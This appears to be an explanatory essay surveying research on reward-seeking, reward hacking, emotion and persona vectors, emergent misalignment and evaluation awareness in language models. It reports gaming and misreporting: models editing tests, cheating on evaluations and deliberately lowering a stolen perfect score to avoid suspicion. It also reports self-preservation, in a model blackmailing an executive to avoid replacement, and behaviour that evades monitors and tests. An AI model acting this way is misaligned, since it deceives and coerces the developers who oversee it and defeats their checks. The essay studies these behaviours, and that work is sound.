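Editing the file separates reward from approval, because a new number in the file doesn't change the grader's opinion of the code. The last row is unclear because there is no reward or verdict to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that without either, nothing would tie the agent's behaviour to its developers' intentions. In a reply to a reader of *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training might produce such agents, its author says that such an agent could still behave well if it did what a good grader would have rewarded.

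Developers usually encounter this problem as reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

But a hack doesn't show why the model did it. A model might skip every difficult test out of a narrow habit, without representing a grader. It might also represent its grader in detail and never cheat, because honest work scores well. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Lowering its score to avoid suspicion fits the pursuit of approval better than the pursuit of reward on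 that task.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on this belief. Telling the model what the grader rewards is an unreliable test, because the model may suspect that it is being tested. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that its grader rewarded something different from what its users wanted, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

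Counting how often a model mentions its grader is also an imperfect measure of reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. A model may also mention the grader and then ignore the grader's preferences.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further. They wrote descriptions of invented worlds. In one, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 news articles, memos, papers and other documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the models can't copy the behaviour.

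Suppose a model trained on these documents starts writing comprehensions. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have taken the fact that the grader rewards comprehensions as evidence that users like them. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

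To remove this ambiguity, the researchers put the grader in conflict with somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer explicit loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂

where rate₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and rate₂ is how often the second does. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows users has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. Because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to move, the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate r with log(r / (1 − r)).

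They also tested the choice between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a right answer, so a change in style should not reflect a change in how well the model can do the task.

### How the balance moved as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Besides the preferences of the grader and users, the documents described those of OpenAI's leadership and the requirements of invented European laws. These four authorities made six pairs. Each pair had three style choices and two directions, so the researchers trained 36 copies of each version, which they tested on 14 kinds of coding task.

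Averaged over all 14, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones did, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. The changes were much smaller when the conflict was between two other authorities. If later versions had simply become more receptive to documents about authority, the gaps between users and OpenAI's leadership should also have grown.

The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of programming exercises in which the model works as an agent. The payments agent's job is more like these exercises, so the average may overstate the increase for such work. The researchers don't know why the results differed, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in more complicated settings.

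The researchers also tested honesty, because style choices are harmless. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

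| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Both copies of the late version mostly did what they had learned the grader rewards. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that a grader running tests would fail an honest refusal. It then made the promise and broke it.

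The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen the documents, so we should not conclude that they taught it to lie. Its behaviour changed most when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who controls the grader, but if a model is honest because honesty is graded, its developers have little reason to trust it where nobody can tell whether it was honest.

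In a second task, the model was under pressure to falsify figures in reports to a regulator. The gap was again small in the early version and large in the late version.

### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose motives they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it still worked for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

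Two models trained by the research organisation Redwood Research gave stronger support. Redwood had rewarded them for passing coding tests without checking how they did it, and both learned to edit the tests. In Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In its version of Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, up from 2. Redwood had also judged that the gpt-oss model had absorbed the cheating more deeply than the Kimi model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

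The trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the experiment's training recipe may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that on a new model nobody could tell whether a missing effect came from the model or the recipe. The positive result for o3 comes from a single training run.

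The method also assumes that the documents change only what the model believes about the authorities. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to cheat can make it cheat more or less. But those documents discussed the model's own conduct, which Højmark and colleagues deliberately left out of theirs. A side effect that was the same for every version also wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training.

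A large gap also doesn't show which of the grader-related goals a model has. The documents say that the grader *rewards* something, so a model would change its behaviour whether it pursued reward, approval, or good grades only as a way to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such related motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that people who first saw o3's reasoning from late in this kind of training often said that the model was only seeking reward on the current task, but the essay concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

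### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for how training spreads such traits. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers report that it held up in tests on different training pipelines and models.

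*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and explores this with a simple mathematical model. The essay divides an AI model's attempts at tasks into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. When the model trains on a single kind of task, reasoning about reward can become dominant because it earns more reward from the start or because the model gets better at it faster. When the model trains on many kinds of task, reasoning about reward has a further advantage if practising it on one kind helps with the others.

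Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among 10 kinds of task. The model then gets 1,000 attempts to practise a trick that works on only one kind. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only 10. In both cases it can practise asking "what will the grader check here?" on all 10,000 attempts, provided that the habit carries over completely from one kind of task to another. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if training was varied enough. The rarer it was at first, the more variety it needed, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

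The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve attempts that reason about reward, although in practice the two approaches probably share most of their skills. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks but is not a form of reward-seeking.

The same is true of trying to do what the user wants, so variety should help that strategy too, and it can't explain on its own why a model would learn to please the grader instead. The most obvious other cause is the grader's mistakes. When the grader rewards bad work or marks down good work, a model that tries to please the grader scores higher than one that tries to do the task well. A company that makes training more varied without making its graders more accurate might therefore get more reward-seeking.

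### An internal signal that accompanies cheating

Researchers at Goodfire looked for reward hacking directly in the activations of three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) running three common agent benchmarks. They found it in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Their examples include copying a remembered solution word for word, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task is an evaluation. These vary widely in seriousness, so 96% should not be read as the share of runs in which a model stole the answers.

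They found a direction by taking a difference of mean activations on simple, artificial code examples. To learn what it represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding the information it would need later in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents a general concept, such as gaming a measure.

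Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that a second language model missed when it read the first model's written reasoning. The probes also use little enough compute to run during every attempt. A company could then stop an attempt before the hack is complete, or find and repair the broken and impossible tasks that encourage cheating.

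A cheating signal doesn't always mean that the agent is cheating. Suppose the payments agent notices that one of the tests would pass whatever the code did, and reports this to the engineers. The agent has to represent the idea of gaming the test to write the report, so the probe might respond as strongly as it would if the agent had exploited the flaw. The engineers would need to know whether the signal differs between agents that exploit a flaw and agents that only describe it.

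The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If 500 of 1,000 runs are hacks, it flags 450 of them and 25 honest runs, so about 95% of its alarms are right. If only 10 are hacks, it flags 9 of them and about 50 honest runs, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. A probe that works well on benchmarks where most runs involve cheating could therefore waste much of a reviewer's time in ordinary use.

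The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* disputes the value of such probes for hacks that can be verified. If a program can already detect a hack from the code, a probe adds little. Probes would be most useful for hacks that leave no visible trace, but those are also the hacks where a probe's accuracy is hardest to confirm.

Højmark and colleagues summarise causal evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. The model was therefore using something along the steered direction to score well, although steering can also disturb other things. In Claude Opus 4.8, a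 monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Training a model against an internal signal may make that signal weaker evidence. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

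### Searching for an objective that somebody planted

A probe for cheating helps only if researchers already suspect cheating. In an *alignment audit*, investigators search a model for hidden objectives or behaviour without knowing what they will find. Researchers can test this skill by planting an objective in a model and asking others to discover it. For research on such audits, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents about what reward models (models that act as graders) supposedly prefer, and the trained models began to act on those preferences. An auditor who saw only these habits would still have to work out that a belief about graders connected them.

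*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on 56 models with planted behaviour. An AI agent questions each model over several turns, then guesses what the behaviour is. The paper compares how much different tools help the agent. Some tools, including sparse autoencoders and steering, examine or change the model's activations. Others work only with text, for example by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting it continue. The most successful agents used text-based tools together with a second model that wrote many varied prompts for them.

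So interpretability wasn't the best way to find most of this planted behaviour. But behaviour is checkable if investigators can provoke it in conversation and recognise it. An objective that affected only the rare failures in a payments system might never appear in an interview, however varied the questions.

Another study found a clearer benefit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work together. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

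h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to carry information about the activation. An investigator can then read a description without deciding in advance which concept to look for. In an automated test where agents had to fully investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents with the baseline tools. They could succeed even without access to the model's training data, which often contains the most direct clues to a planted objective.

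The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two copies need only use words in the same way, as with the reporters that might pass information to a second AI in code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they confirmed their main findings about Claude with other methods. An auditor would be wise to treat each description as a lead to confirm with other methods too.

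### Is there a goal inside the network?

Perhaps none of these methods will ever find a goal, because a "goal" is an observer's summary of the model's behaviour rather than a component of the model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" in this way. Saying that an AI has a motivation helps predict what it will do, but does not imply that anything inside the AI is structured like a motivation. The essay counts even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" as a motivation.

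Several findings support this view. The maze agents' choices fitted a simple list of scores, though nobody had looked for the scores inside them. Current models also behave less consistently than a single stored goal would suggest. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes their attempts to score well by unintended means as routine but "still somewhat incoherent". *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Steering along some directions that represent emotions can also make a model cheat more, so a change in cheating need not come from a change in what the model is trying to achieve.

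But the behaviour of the two copies of o3 is hard to explain without referring to something inside them. They started from the same network, faced the same task and broke their promises at rates of 87% and 9%. The documents they had seen contained no examples of this behaviour, but differed in their descriptions of the grader and OpenAI's leadership. Each copy must therefore have stored some of that information and used it when deciding whether to keep the promise. The stored information meets the definition of an internal concept that the model uses, even though no one has located it in o3's activations.

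"Reward-seeking" may be an observer's name for a combination of things in the network. The network might represent who is grading and what they reward, and tend to act on both. That tendency could be spread over many parameters and be stronger in some situations than in others. Developers may be able to influence which parameters it forms in. Hu, Ward and colleagues, who had warned about penalising detected hacks, used those hacks to update only a designated set of parameters, which they removed after training. The models still learned the intended task but hacked less, and the removal also prevented hacks that the monitors couldn't detect. They have tried this only on small models with simple monitors.

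The payments company can learn something about its agent without settling where a goal is located. It could train one copy on documents saying that the company's reviewers always check how code handles simultaneous transactions, and another on documents saying that they never do. If only the first copy handled such transactions carefully, the agent's care would depend on whether it expected a check. The engineers could measure this by counting how often each copy locks a record before changing it, without having to judge whether the code was safe.

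## Emotion concepts and character traits that change conduct

An agent's conduct may depend on more than its goals and what it expects reviewers to check. Suppose the payments agent has failed the same test eleven times and has nearly used up its token budget. A person in that position might cut corners out of desperation, and the same desperation could lead them to cheat on an exam or a tax return.

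A language model could learn this pattern while training to predict text, most of it written by humans, because desperate characters in stories behave differently from calm ones. Developers then train the same network to write as an assistant character. If the concept "desperate" becomes active while the model writes as that character, it could change what the assistant does in coding, email or bookkeeping. Because the concept isn't tied to one task, it could affect both work that people can check and work that they can't.

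### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for such concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. The model wrote short stories in which a character experiences one of the emotions, without naming it. With 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, this made 205,200 stories.
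3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each one, starting at the 50th token, where the emotion should be apparent.
4. For each emotion, they averaged over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave a first version of its vector.
5. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions that together account for half of the variation, and removed these from each vector by projection, as in an ablation.

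The researchers tested whether the vectors respond to more than vocabulary by changing one number in an otherwise fixed prompt. In the prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the dose changes from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, early layers show no clear difference, but the "terrified" vector becomes much more active in later layers. The user sounds cheerful in both versions, so the vector can't be tracking only the mood of the words.

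The researchers then tested whether the model uses the vectors. They had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

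Next they steered the model while it read half of the activities, adding a vector half as long as a typical activation (a strength of 0.5). The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point lead means that an activity would be chosen over its rival about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the more positively a vector correlated with preference, the more steering with it tended to raise the scores (correlation 0.85).

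### Cheating and blackmail

Conduct matters more than preferences between imaginary activities. In one evaluation, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The model tested was an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely uses blackmail.

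Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail to 72%, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

Other emotions show that conduct does not always get worse as emotions get more negative. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* reports that activating "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model agree with users when it shouldn't. A company that turned up "calm" to stop its agent from rigging tests might therefore get an agent that defers too readily to a mistaken reviewer.

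The reward-hacking experiment used coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector's activation started low, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the numbers in the tests. It fell once the tests passed. Depending on the steering, the model cheated in about 5% to 70% of attempts.

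The model's written reasoning did not always reveal the change. When the "calm" concept was weaker, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. When the "desperate" concept was stronger, cheating increased by just as much, but the reasoning was composed and methodical in some of the cases Anthropic examined. Someone who read only the payments agent's notes could therefore miss a state that was making it more likely to cheat.

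### What other models show

Researchers have replicated the arrangement of the vectors better than their effects. In Claude, the direction along which the vectors vary most has a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people consider each emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 in a Gemma model that had never been trained as an assistant. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found correlations that peaked at 0.76 and 0.83 in two other open models. A second direction's correlation with the intensity of emotions depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with one set and no more than 0.21 with the other.

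This arrangement is weak evidence that a model uses the vectors. Hollowell found much of the arrangement in the numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before any layer has run, including a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness. Neither replication steered the model.

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. The differences were in the expected directions, but each condition had only 100 runs. If steering had no effect, a gap at least as large as the biggest one, between 82% and 91%, would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. Evidence that emotion concepts can strongly change misconduct therefore still comes mainly from one model.

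### Functional emotions and feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions". They mean that it behaves somewhat like a person who has that emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they did not test whether it does.

Goldenberg and Gross object even to the functional claim. They argue that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and that these changes last for a while. A language model, by contrast, performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token, regardless of the values of its emotion vectors. They note that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept of fear than like fear. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly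 concludes that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

This is partly a dispute about what counts as an emotion, and predicting a model's conduct doesn't require settling it. A learned concept of desperation that raises the rate of blackmail is dangerous whether or not it is an emotion.

The emotion vectors are mostly local: they represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. "Desperate" was active while Claude read other people's desperate emails, before it became active for Alex. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represents the assistant's mood, although the model can still use what it computed for earlier tokens. A monitor should therefore read the vectors where the model writes its own part. Readings taken just before the assistant's reply predicted the reply's emotional content better than readings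 at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

### Bad code and a bad character

Training can change a model's conduct more permanently than emotions, which come and go within a conversation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this emergent misalignment disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code must have mattered. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions, at 20% for eight selected questions and 6% for a wider set of 48.

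Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. General training teaches a model to write in the voice of many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Because a malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to supply insecure code, fine-tuning on such code can fit the examples by strengthening that character, along with its other habits. The concepts "write insecure code" and "write what a malicious character would" both fit the examples, but they lead to different answers about who should rule the world.

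The OpenAI researchers searched for the character inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activation had increased. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of these, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to make a model drop its safeguards. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

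Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and different features led to different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model matched the pattern of misconduct produced by any single feature, so a model's bad character probably comes from a mixture of features.

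Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. When they steered models that had been fine-tuned on good advice, one feature, again connected with attempts to make an assistant "evil", made 62% of a Gemma model's answers misaligned.

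A control experiment used features picked at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning. In the three models compared, these random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, while features chosen for their meaning did so 2% to 5% of the time. Choosing features by meaning therefore helps find those that induce misalignment, although four in five of the chosen features did not.

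### Models that resist

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect of training on insecure code in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In one test, models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

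These results seem to conflict with those of Vetter and colleagues, who found misalignment in all four of their much smaller models. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues found that bad advice causes more misalignment than insecure code, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also used their own test prompts and scoring.

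Misalignment has no natural unit, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that its measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Misalignment may also be less general than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their compliance with harmful requests, measured by a standard test, was largely unaffected.

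### Forecasting a trait from training data

If a trait depends on an internal concept, developers might predict whether training on a dataset will produce the trait by measuring how strongly the dataset activates that concept. Chen and colleagues' *Persona vectors* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method for this. Given a trait's name, such as "sycophancy", and a description, the method automatically generates prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations when it displays the trait and when it does not.

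Chen and colleagues tested the vectors by steering two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The "evil" vector led the models to talk about unethical acts, the "sycophancy" vector led them to flatter the user, and the "hallucination" vector led them to make up facts. The vectors also became active before a response began, so they could be used to predict which trait it would show.

The researchers gave each training example a *projection difference*, an estimate of how much training on it would strengthen a trait. They tested this on a large collection of real conversations between people and language models. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest-scoring examples typically showed less. The pattern held even after another language model had removed the examples that openly showed the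 trait. Some of the remaining examples looked harmless, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector.

Wang and colleagues found that monitoring a model's internal features can also reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. They trained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. Activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on their main misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but it had become more deceptive in other ways.

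These forecasts have failed in at least one important case. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A developer who judged the documents only by the features they activated would have wrongly predicted that they would reliably cause misalignment. The form of the training examples therefore matters as well as the concepts they contain. All the positive results also depend on somebody choosing a trait or a test of misconduct in advance.

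### From "can cause" to "did cause"

Steering towards "calm" can stop blackmail even if desperation played no part in the 22% of runs in which the model blackmailed without steering, so the effect doesn't show that desperation was the cause. Vetter and colleagues reached 62% with one feature, well above the 35% that fine-tuning produced, so their experiment put the model in a more extreme state than the one it was meant to explain.

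The recordings from the impossible coding tasks add evidence from an unsteered model, whose "desperate" vector rose before it cheated. But repeated failure could have caused both the rise and the cheating. After several honest attempts had failed, cheating was the only way left to pass, so the model might have cheated even if the vector had not risen.

Changing the concept within the natural run would give stronger evidence. The researchers could take a run that ended in blackmail, return to the point just before the decision, and replay it many times, because the model picks its words partly at random. They would leave the activations alone in half of the replays and, in the rest, set the "desperate" reading to its average in runs without blackmail. If 80% of the unaltered replays ended in blackmail, a rate of 20% in the altered ones would mean that desperation accounts for most of the risk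 in that situation, while a rate of 78% would mean that it accounts for almost none. A third set of replays, with an equally large change in a random direction, would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

The payments engineers could use this test to find out why their agent rewrote a software test so that it always passes, because a program can check each replay for that change. If nobody could recognise a fault in the code, the engineers could not count how many replays contained it.

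Whether a concept caused what a model learned in training is a separate question. Nadaf has come closest to answering it, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same responses after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one that described the speaker as careful. Because only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected who seemed to be speaking. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated subjects and found that they lay largely along the same few directions.

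Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The model therefore had the concept before the harmful training, and the concept seems to have been necessary for that training to produce broad misconduct.

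However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the broad misconduct may have disappeared only because the model had nothing to generalise from. Schreiber and Goldstein's work suggests a way to test this. In the models that became misaligned, an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code developed before the misalignment appeared. Researchers could first let a model learn the narrow task, then remove the directions from that point on and see whether it keeps the skill without acquiring the misaligned character.

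## The model's belief that it is being tested

Researchers usually study an agent's conduct by testing it, and the agent may represent that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This is called *evaluation awareness*. The payments agent might detect that a company name sounds invented, or that a fault is too conveniently placed in the first file it opens. If it then takes more care than it would on a real job, its good results show only how it behaves when it believes it is being tested.

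The concept "do good work when tested" is unusually hard to rule out. Engineers can separate most rival concepts by inventing a case where they lead to different behaviour. But this one differs from "do good work" only in cases the agent doesn't recognise as tests, so adding tests it does recognise won't separate them. Suppose the agent misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests. By a standard statistical rule, we can be 95% confident that its rate of misconduct in such situations is below about 0.3%. If it recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit on its rate of misconduct in those cases rises to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the results set no upper limit on that rate.

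### Representing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model can represent that it is being tested without saying so, and saying so doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared this representation with explicit mentions of testing in six open models. The researchers derived a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one version specified "a real user" and the other "an AI evaluator". At the best layer, this direction separated an honesty benchmark from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

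However, the models rarely mentioned a test. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark. The direction's correlation with the judge's score stayed below 0.19, so it also did not identify the prompts where the models did mention a test. Having so few mentions limited how high the correlation could be, but in most of the models it was no better than a random direction's. Steering four of the models towards "evaluation" still raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

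Models can mention being tested less often even as they get better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests of two successive Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only those would have thought recognition was declining. The developer may also be reading a summary of the model's reasoning, which can leave mentions out. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear awareness of being tested in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

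A model can also behave differently in a test without mentioning the test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. The researchers regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0% more in tests, and a smaller one used them 65.3% more.

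To check detectors prompt by prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it represented the prompt as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used the symbol 5.0% of the time. The rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt described the conversation as an evaluation, and fell to zero when the prompt stated that it was not one. The researchers tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with three families of methods. The best method in each family had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, and on one dataset all three performed close to chance.

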